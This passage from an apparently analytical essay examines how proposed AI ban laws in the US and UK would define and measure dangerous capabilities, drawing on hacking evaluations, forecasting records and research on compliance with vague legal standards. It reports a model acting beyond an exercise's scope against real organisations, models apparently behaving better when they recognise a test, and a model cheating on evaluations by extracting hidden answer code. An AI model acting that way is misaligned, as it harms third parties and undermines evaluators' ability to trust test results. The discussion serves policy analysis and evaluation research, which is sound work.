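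The gap between the same generations appears smaller on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

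Part of the difference comes from how the tests count success. If an attack has 32 steps and a model must get every one right, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes the attack about 3% of the time. At 99% a step, it finishes about 72% of the time. A modest improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. AISI found that, on an earlier network with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in three of ten attempts. A developer would have had some warning from counting steps, but none from counting only finished attacks. The UK Bill's main definition is also all-or-nothing, because it depends on whether a system can defeat the authorities rather than on how far it would get.

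OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra came from testing a model that already existed. Before the release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of hacking ability. A model qualifies if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The company later concluded that Astra had reached this level. A warning at that stage is early enough for a developer to comply with a ban on deployment, but if development itself is banned, the crime may already have been committed.

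Testing during training could provide an earlier warning and need not cost much. A dozen attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 a run, which is trivial for a company that can afford a large training run. Having a suitable test ready is harder than paying for it. A half-trained model may also lack abilities that the finished one will have, so a good result halfway through offers only limited reassurance.

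### Forecasts of progress

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists. The best AI score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

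A December 2024 survey asked more than a thousand professional researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Some forecasts were accurate, however. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Hacking is a precursor under both bills, so forecasters were least accurate about an ability that could determine whether someone had committed a crime.

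Todd attributes part of his own error to misreading low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A model that scores 5% on a dangerous task is only four doublings from 80%, though its score may look too low to worry about. He also found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. That record would help prosecutors, because it suggests that the most likely defendants were among the people best able to foresee AI progress.

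These forecasts concern the best score that any model will reach by a given date, while a laboratory's lawyer needs a forecast for one training run. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a well-known attempt at such a forecast. Using much smaller models, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next word of a text. It also predicted the success rate on a set of programming problems, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Loss falls smoothly as computation increases, which makes it easy to forecast, but it would be a poor basis for a criminal law because it does not show whether a model can break into a computer.

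Companies still allow for surprises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

The direction of change in AI capabilities is easier to foresee than the amount. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company that trains a better programming assistant can therefore expect it to be better at hacking too. An unwanted by-product would probably not count as "designed" under clause 7 of the UK draft, but it could still trigger clause 8's presumption of substantial risk.

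### What a low score proves

A developer that wants reassurance needs to show that its model lacks an ability, which is much harder than showing that it has one. AISI calls its Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that fails to break into the network may only have needed better tools or more time.

A model may also behave differently when its output shows that it has recognised a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In AISI's follow-up in October, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push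 Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the improvement. It might come from better training, or from the models recognising the test, in which case the good results might not carry over to ordinary use.

The finding is about the models' behavior rather than their abilities, so it is less relevant to hacking scores than to traits such as the capacity to deceive humans, which the Ban Act also lists.

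In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside reviewers from METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

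Prosecutors have to prove that a model had the ability, and a high test score is good evidence of that. But a company that wants to know before training whether it will be safe from prosecution has to rely on low scores from its earlier models, which are weaker evidence.

### Small changes that raise a score

The Ban Act summary covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Changing settings may be enough to produce a large gain. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out by trial and error. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics.

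The cause was partly the software that connected the model to the games. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record instead of cutting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

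Nobody retrained the model, and changing two settings is easy. If a statute had banned systems that score above 30% on this benchmark, Sol would have been legal with one connecting program and illegal with the other. A court could limit "easily" to methods people knew of when the company released the model, but that would not settle this case, because a developer can know that a setting exists without knowing how it affects a score.

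AISI tested versions with the safeguards off, which is a simpler modification. The developer can make that change at will. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, Thesis9 reports. A definition that covers what a system can easily be modified to do would therefore have to apply to the model without its safeguards. Refusals that a company had trained into the model would not count in the company's favor, even if they worked well in public use.

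### One model under the Ban Act

Whether a ban would cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, depends heavily on the test used. According to Stan, the main definition in the introduced bill requires a system to beat people in most domains or tasks. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar also covered a system that only matches people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks.

| Measure | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Does it exceed people? |
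|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem | Yes, on that problem |
| ARC-AGI-3, official software | 13.3% | Probably not |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% | Unclear without a matching human score |
| Irregular's attacks on real systems | 14% of easy, 15% of medium, 17% of hard, no Elite | Depends on which people |
| Zero Energy | No successes | Unknown |
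| METR's software tasks | No firm figure | Unknown |

A prosecutor could cite the model's mathematical result, which no mathematician had achieved, while the defence would cite its results on the puzzle games. Both would be describing the evidence accurately, and the bill does not specify which test represents a domain or how much one exceptional result should count against many ordinary failures.

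Several of the tests also provide no direct comparison with people. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network, as Thesis9 points out, but some news coverage compared that time with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run attacking it, which took just over five hours. To learn whether a model "exceeds" human hackers, examiners would have to test both on the same network under the same conditions. The result would also depend on whom the examiners recruited, since an ordinary office worker would presumably never get in.

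The figure in the last row is missing for a different reason. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, since counting them as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures. The cheating is also evidence of a separate trait on the Ban Act's list, the ability to get around restrictions.

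The precursor provision applies much more clearly to the same model. As Reason describes it, the provision has no minimum score, so a model that succeeds in 14% of easy attacks on real systems has some capacity to hack into computers. Sol would therefore probably fall outside the introduced bill's main definition but still be covered by the precursor ban, which supports Reason's claim that the bill covers AI already in use.

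### "Material improvement" in the UK draft

Under Clause 13 of the UK draft, an expert evaluator judges whether a precursor skill has shown a "meaningful increase", so the standard requires no comparison with humans. It works well for large changes, because any competent evaluator who saw the Zero Energy results would call the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra meaningful.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168, both by more than 60%, according to Constantin's figures. Two evaluators could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the increase in capacity is "meaningful". One might see no increase, because the newer model broke into nothing that the older one could not. Another might find the increase obvious, because the same budget now pays for two and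 a half times as many attacks.

The draft also doesn't say what the evaluator should compare the system with. Clause 13 refers to an increase in "the AI system's capacity", which suggests comparing a system with itself at an earlier stage. A model trained from scratch starts with no ability to hack, so on that reading even a mediocre new model shows a large improvement. If the comparison is with the developer's previous model, a developer that has never built one has no baseline. If it is with the best model on the market, a developer could greatly increase its model's hacking ability and remain within the law as long as a competitor's model was better at hacking.

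Expert difficulty labels are not a reliable basis for a threshold either. In Irregular's results, both models did slightly or substantially better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones. A threshold that gave extra weight to hard tasks would reflect the task writers' expectations rather than how difficult the tasks were for the models.

Evaluators who studied the matter closely have already differed over a comparable threshold. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential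 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous risk report.

The evidence on this subject can be informal. For its February report, Anthropic surveyed its own staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for this, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a no. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

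Clause 13 contains one real protection. The expert must judge on "evidence reasonably available at the relevant time", so prosecutors could not rely on a technique discovered a year later. But the draft does not define the relevant time, and the evidence available when a run starts is very different from that available when it ends.

### Which of these problems makes a law vague

A court that followed Williams would distinguish an unclear standard from a fact that is hard to prove. One way to tell them apart is to give two qualified evaluators all the test results and see whether they still disagree about what the law covers.

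The jump on Zero Energy would not make a statute vague. Suppose a statute banned any model that, when tested without safeguards, breaks into that network in at least half of twelve attempts. It would clearly ban GPT-6.2 Astra and allow GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's developer might not have foreseen the result, but that would bear on whether it acted knowingly or recklessly, not on whether the statute was clear. Even then, surprise would not necessarily be a defense. A company that has published a warning that capabilities might change suddenly would struggle to convince a jury that it never considered the possibility. A jury could also find that repeated underestimates across the industry gave every developer reason to leave a wide margin.

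The two evaluators could know everything about the Astra models and still disagree about "meaningful". With all of Sol's scores, they could still disagree about "most" domains in the introduced bill or "a broad range" of them in the summary. More testing would not settle these disagreements because the evaluators, like the chemists in Forbes, lack a rule for turning the results into an answer. The three quoted phrases are the ones that a vagueness challenge could reach.

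The definitions based on dangerous effects have both problems, because a developer could not forecast whether its model would be able to disempower humanity, and examiners have no agreed way to find out afterwards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to seize control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She also sees great uncertainty, even over months, about whether self-improving AI will suddenly become able to topple states.

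A legislature can remove much of the disagreement about measurement by fixing the conditions of a test as well as the score. For a hacking test, the rule would have to specify whether the safeguards are off, which tools and settings the model gets, how many attempts it can make, how much it can spend, and whether cheating counts. A replacement test would also have to be ready. Zero Energy took five months to build, but models solved it the first time AISI used it, so its success rate could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

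## Research on how people respond to unclear rules

A company that does not know what "greatly accelerate" means may avoid anything that might qualify, go ahead and hope for a lenient court, or adopt a reading that suits its plans. An economic model from the 1980s explains when doubt about a rule makes people too cautious and when it makes them too bold. Later experiments have studied how people read and obey unclear rules.

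### When doubt makes people cautious or bold

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, consider someone who must choose how far to go before a court decides how far was too far. If the penalty is fixed, the person chooses the conduct x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

B(x) − P(x) × D

A higher x means more profit for the actor and more danger for everyone else. B(x) is the actor's benefit. P(x) is the probability of punishment, which rises with x because bolder conduct is more likely to cross the line that the court eventually draws. D is the penalty, in the same units as the benefit. (The working paper writes F for the probability and K for a fixed fine.)

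Under a clear law, P jumps from zero to one at the line, and a large enough penalty keeps the actor exactly there. Uncertainty about the line has two opposite effects. Someone who crosses it may escape punishment, which encourages crossing, but each step back also lowers the chance of punishment, which encourages caution. The outcome depends on whether one more unit of x adds more to the benefit or to the expected penalty.

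Suppose a ban forbids models that "greatly" accelerate AI research. The legislators meant any speed-up above 50% but did not put the number in the law. A company can choose how much its model speeds up research, and a conviction would cost it $100 million. Its lawyers might expect a court to draw the line close to 50% (narrow doubt), or they might think the line could be anywhere from 0 to 100% (wide doubt).

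| Speed-up, x | Benefit, B(x) | P(x), narrow doubt | Expected gain | P(x), wide doubt | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $60m | 0% | $60m | 30% | $30m |
| 40% | $80m | 10% | $70m | 40% | $40m |
| 50% | $96m | 50% | $46m | 50% | $46m |
| 60% | $108m | 90% | $18m | 60% | $48m |
| 70% | $116m | 100% | $16m | 70% | $46m |

If the limit were clear, the company would choose 50%. If its lawyers are slightly unsure where the limit is, the company drops to 40%, because going from 40% to 50% would raise the chance of conviction from 10% to 50%. If they are very unsure, it goes up to 60%, because stopping at 50% would still leave a 50% chance of conviction and going further adds only ten percentage points to that chance. In both cases, the lawyers' estimate of the limit is right on average. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can distort conduct in either direction even when courts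 are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient.

The example assumes that the company controls the speed-up exactly. According to Calfee and Craswell, when a defendant only partly controls a result, the effect on the probability of punishment is the same as that of an uncertain standard, so the model also applies to a precise capability threshold.

### What a very large penalty does

Under wide doubt, each extra percentage point of speed-up near 50% is worth about $1.4 million and adds one percentage point to the chance of conviction. A penalty of $140 million would therefore bring the company back to 50%. If each point below 30% is worth $2 million, the company does best not to start at all when the penalty is above $200 million. Under narrow doubt, even a $1 billion penalty would only bring the company back to 30%, where it runs no risk of conviction.

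For an individual, a long prison term is a very large penalty (D). A salaried engineer gets a small share of a project's benefit and could spend 20 years in prison, so she may refuse to work on a project that her employer's shareholders would accept. Calfee and Craswell also find that risk aversion makes people more cautious, at least when offenders pay for the full harm.

Harsher penalties can deter only so much, though. For a founder who expects superintelligence to put him beyond the reach of any court, P is close to zero, so multiplying it by a life sentence changes little. Prosecutors and juries might also hesitate to impose a very harsh penalty in a doubtful case, which would lower P for everyone.

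The penalty for a slight violation also matters. If it starts near zero and grows with the extra harm, the model predicts that people will be too bold and never too cautious. If it starts high, people have a reason to stay well within the legal limit. Under the Ban Act's 20-year maximum, judges can punish a slight violation lightly, which would reduce the chilling effect on lawful work but make slight violations more attractive. Someone who thinks a single violation could be fatal would probably accept the chilling effect.

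Companies have reason to dislike vague rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that a firm already at its best level of compliance gains little by adjusting to greater uncertainty, but loses a good deal from the higher chance that a regulator will disapprove. Large, well-advised corporations therefore lobby for clarity and will accept less favourable rules to get it. The paper's abstract gives an exception: firms that care only about the average outcome benefit from legal uncertainty if they act only with advance approval from a cautious regulator. Presumably they lose little from a refusal they expected and gain from an unexpected approval. AI companies might see uncertainty in the Ban Act's charter system the same way, although they would lose time waiting for an answer.

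### Experiments on compliance

The model assumes that people calculate correctly. *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) found that people were more deterred when the size or probability of a penalty was uncertain, even if the average penalty stayed the same. This suggests that people are more cautious than the model predicts. But they may react differently to doubt about what the law forbids than to doubt about the penalty.

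*Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) compared specific rules (like a speed limit) with open standards (like a duty to drive reasonably). The two had similar effects on compliance when participants had no information about social norms, but their effects differed when participants had such information. This could matter a great deal in AI, where a handful of companies watch one another closely. If every rival trains models that speed up research, an engineer may conclude that "greatly" must mean something more than what they all do.

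In 2018 Boussalis, Feldman and Smith published an experiment in which participants edited a document under either detailed or vague instructions. The researchers also varied whether the instructions mentioned good faith and whether anyone would monitor the work. Participants with detailed instructions edited better. This supports precise rules on matters such as filtering training data, where a developer needs to know what to do. The result is less informative about evasion, since an editor has little to gain from leaving mistakes in a text.

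These experiments tested individuals, with little at stake. No researcher has asked an AI company's leaders to weigh a billion-dollar training run against prison, with competitors ready to go ahead if they stop. Companies also make decisions through committees and lawyers, who may correct one person's mistake or persuade each other to make one together. The experiments therefore give some idea of how people respond to wording, but they cannot predict how many training runs a vague ban would stop.

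### How preferences affect readings

P(x) in the model is the actor's own estimate, and people's estimates tend to favour the side they want to win. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani first studied this with nearly 1,000 law students. According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, policy preferences strongly biased students' answers about whether they themselves found a statute ambiguous, but not their answers about whether ordinary readers would agree on its meaning. Students with strong preferences were much less likely to call a statute ambiguous.

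In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) extended the work to how people interpret statutes, surveying more than 1,500 law students. In one case, a man had sold a sexual film of a minor, and the students had to decide whether the word "knowingly" in the statute required proof that he knew the performer's age. The researchers told them to set their policy preferences aside.

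Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fitted the words better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When other students had to say which reading ordinary readers would prefer, the gap almost vanished, with 37% of the government's strong supporters and 40% of the defendant's choosing the government's reading. A later version, *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022), draws the same two conclusions.

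Students also tended to predict that a court would agree with them. In the two cases for which Farnsworth and colleagues report figures, this effect was less than half as large as the effect on the students' own readings. It still matters for legal advice, because a company lawyer who wants a training run to be lawful may sincerely underestimate the risk of conviction. A prosecutor who fears superintelligence may just as sincerely think that the same words clearly prohibit the run.

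The research tested students rather than judges, but a first year of law school made no significant difference in earlier rounds. Katz, at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tested 339 legal practitioners and 300 laypeople. Sympathy for one side influenced their decisions, but less when they were told to follow the law's plain meaning than when they were told to consider the legislature's intention or policy. Farnsworth and colleagues found that asking students for their own view of the ordinary meaning had no such advantage. In their studies, only asking how other people would read the text reliably reduced the bias, though it did not always remove it. A laboratory could therefore ask an outside lawyer how engineers with no stake in the project would read the ban.

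### Whether anyone knows the law

A precisely worded law deters only people who know what it says. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argued in 2004 that criminal rules often fail to deter because potential offenders do not know them, do not think about them when they act, or expect to gain more than they lose. In an earlier survey with Kevin Carlsmith, they found that residents of American states with different laws gave much the same answers when asked what their state's law was. People tended to assume that the law matched their own moral views.

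This objection is much weaker for a company that pays lawyers to read the statute before a training run and has months to consider their advice. It still applies to a university group, a volunteer who modifies a downloaded model, or an engineer who makes dozens of technical choices a week without consulting anyone. They would have to rely on moral intuition, which is useful for recognizing theft but not for judging how much acceleration of AI research is too much.

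### Deliberate vagueness

Some scholars think a degree of vagueness is useful because people who know exactly what the law prohibits can do anything just short of it. *Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse* (Kahan 1997) uses this point to argue for "prudent obfuscation". The Analogue Act applies the same reasoning. Congress wrote the offence in general terms, so courts can apply it to new drugs and chemists have less reason to invent them. This approach works only if courts refuse to excuse people who misread the law.

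Kahan's main example is Julio Marrero, a federal prison guard whom police arrested for carrying an unlicensed pistol in a Manhattan club. New York exempted "peace officers", and Marrero thought the exemption covered him. One judge agreed and dismissed the charge, but a higher court reinstated it, and in 1987 the state's highest court upheld his conviction four to three. Kahan argues that excusing Marrero would have rewarded people for searching the gun laws for gaps.

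In *Behavioral Equity*, Feldman and Smith (2013) similarly argue that the ambiguous standards of equity, a body of judge-made law, make it harder for people to exploit loopholes in specific rules. Samuel Buell, in a 2011 article on evasion, gives more weight to the defendant's state of mind. Under his approach, a broad law can reach people who knowingly defeat its purpose, while good faith protects those who make an honest mistake.

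The argument is attractive for an AI ban because companies could get around a numerical limit by dividing one large run into two. It also fits the rule in Boyce that those who deliberately go near the line bear the risk of crossing it. But it depends on honest people having some other reason to stay away from the line. A drug dealer knows that his trade is disreputable, whereas AI engineers do work that investors, universities and governments encourage. If courts also refused to excuse engineers' honest mistakes, the law would punish people for misjudging a vague standard, as Pennsylvania's viability rule did in Colautti.

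Vagueness also gives prosecutors more power. They could threaten a company with charges based on a broad reading of the ban and obtain a settlement, so no court would decide whether that reading was correct. Companies would then infer what the ban prohibits from what prosecutors had demanded of their rivals.

The effect on safety research may be worse, because a vague law does not deter everyone equally. In the earlier example, the company under wide doubt chose a 60% speed-up despite a $100 million penalty. A non-profit studying the same kind of model to find its dangers might face the same penalty but get only a tenth of the benefit at every level. Each point of speed-up would be worth at most $200,000 to it and would add $1 million to its expected penalty, so it would never start. The law would then prevent the safety research while the company still exceeded the limit that the legislators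 intended.

Nobody has measured this effect in AI safety research, but computer security has had a similar problem. The main American hacking law forbids access to a computer "without authorization", and researchers who look for weaknesses in other people's systems have long worried that it covers them. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. Researchers cannot enforce this policy in court, and the department can withdraw it.
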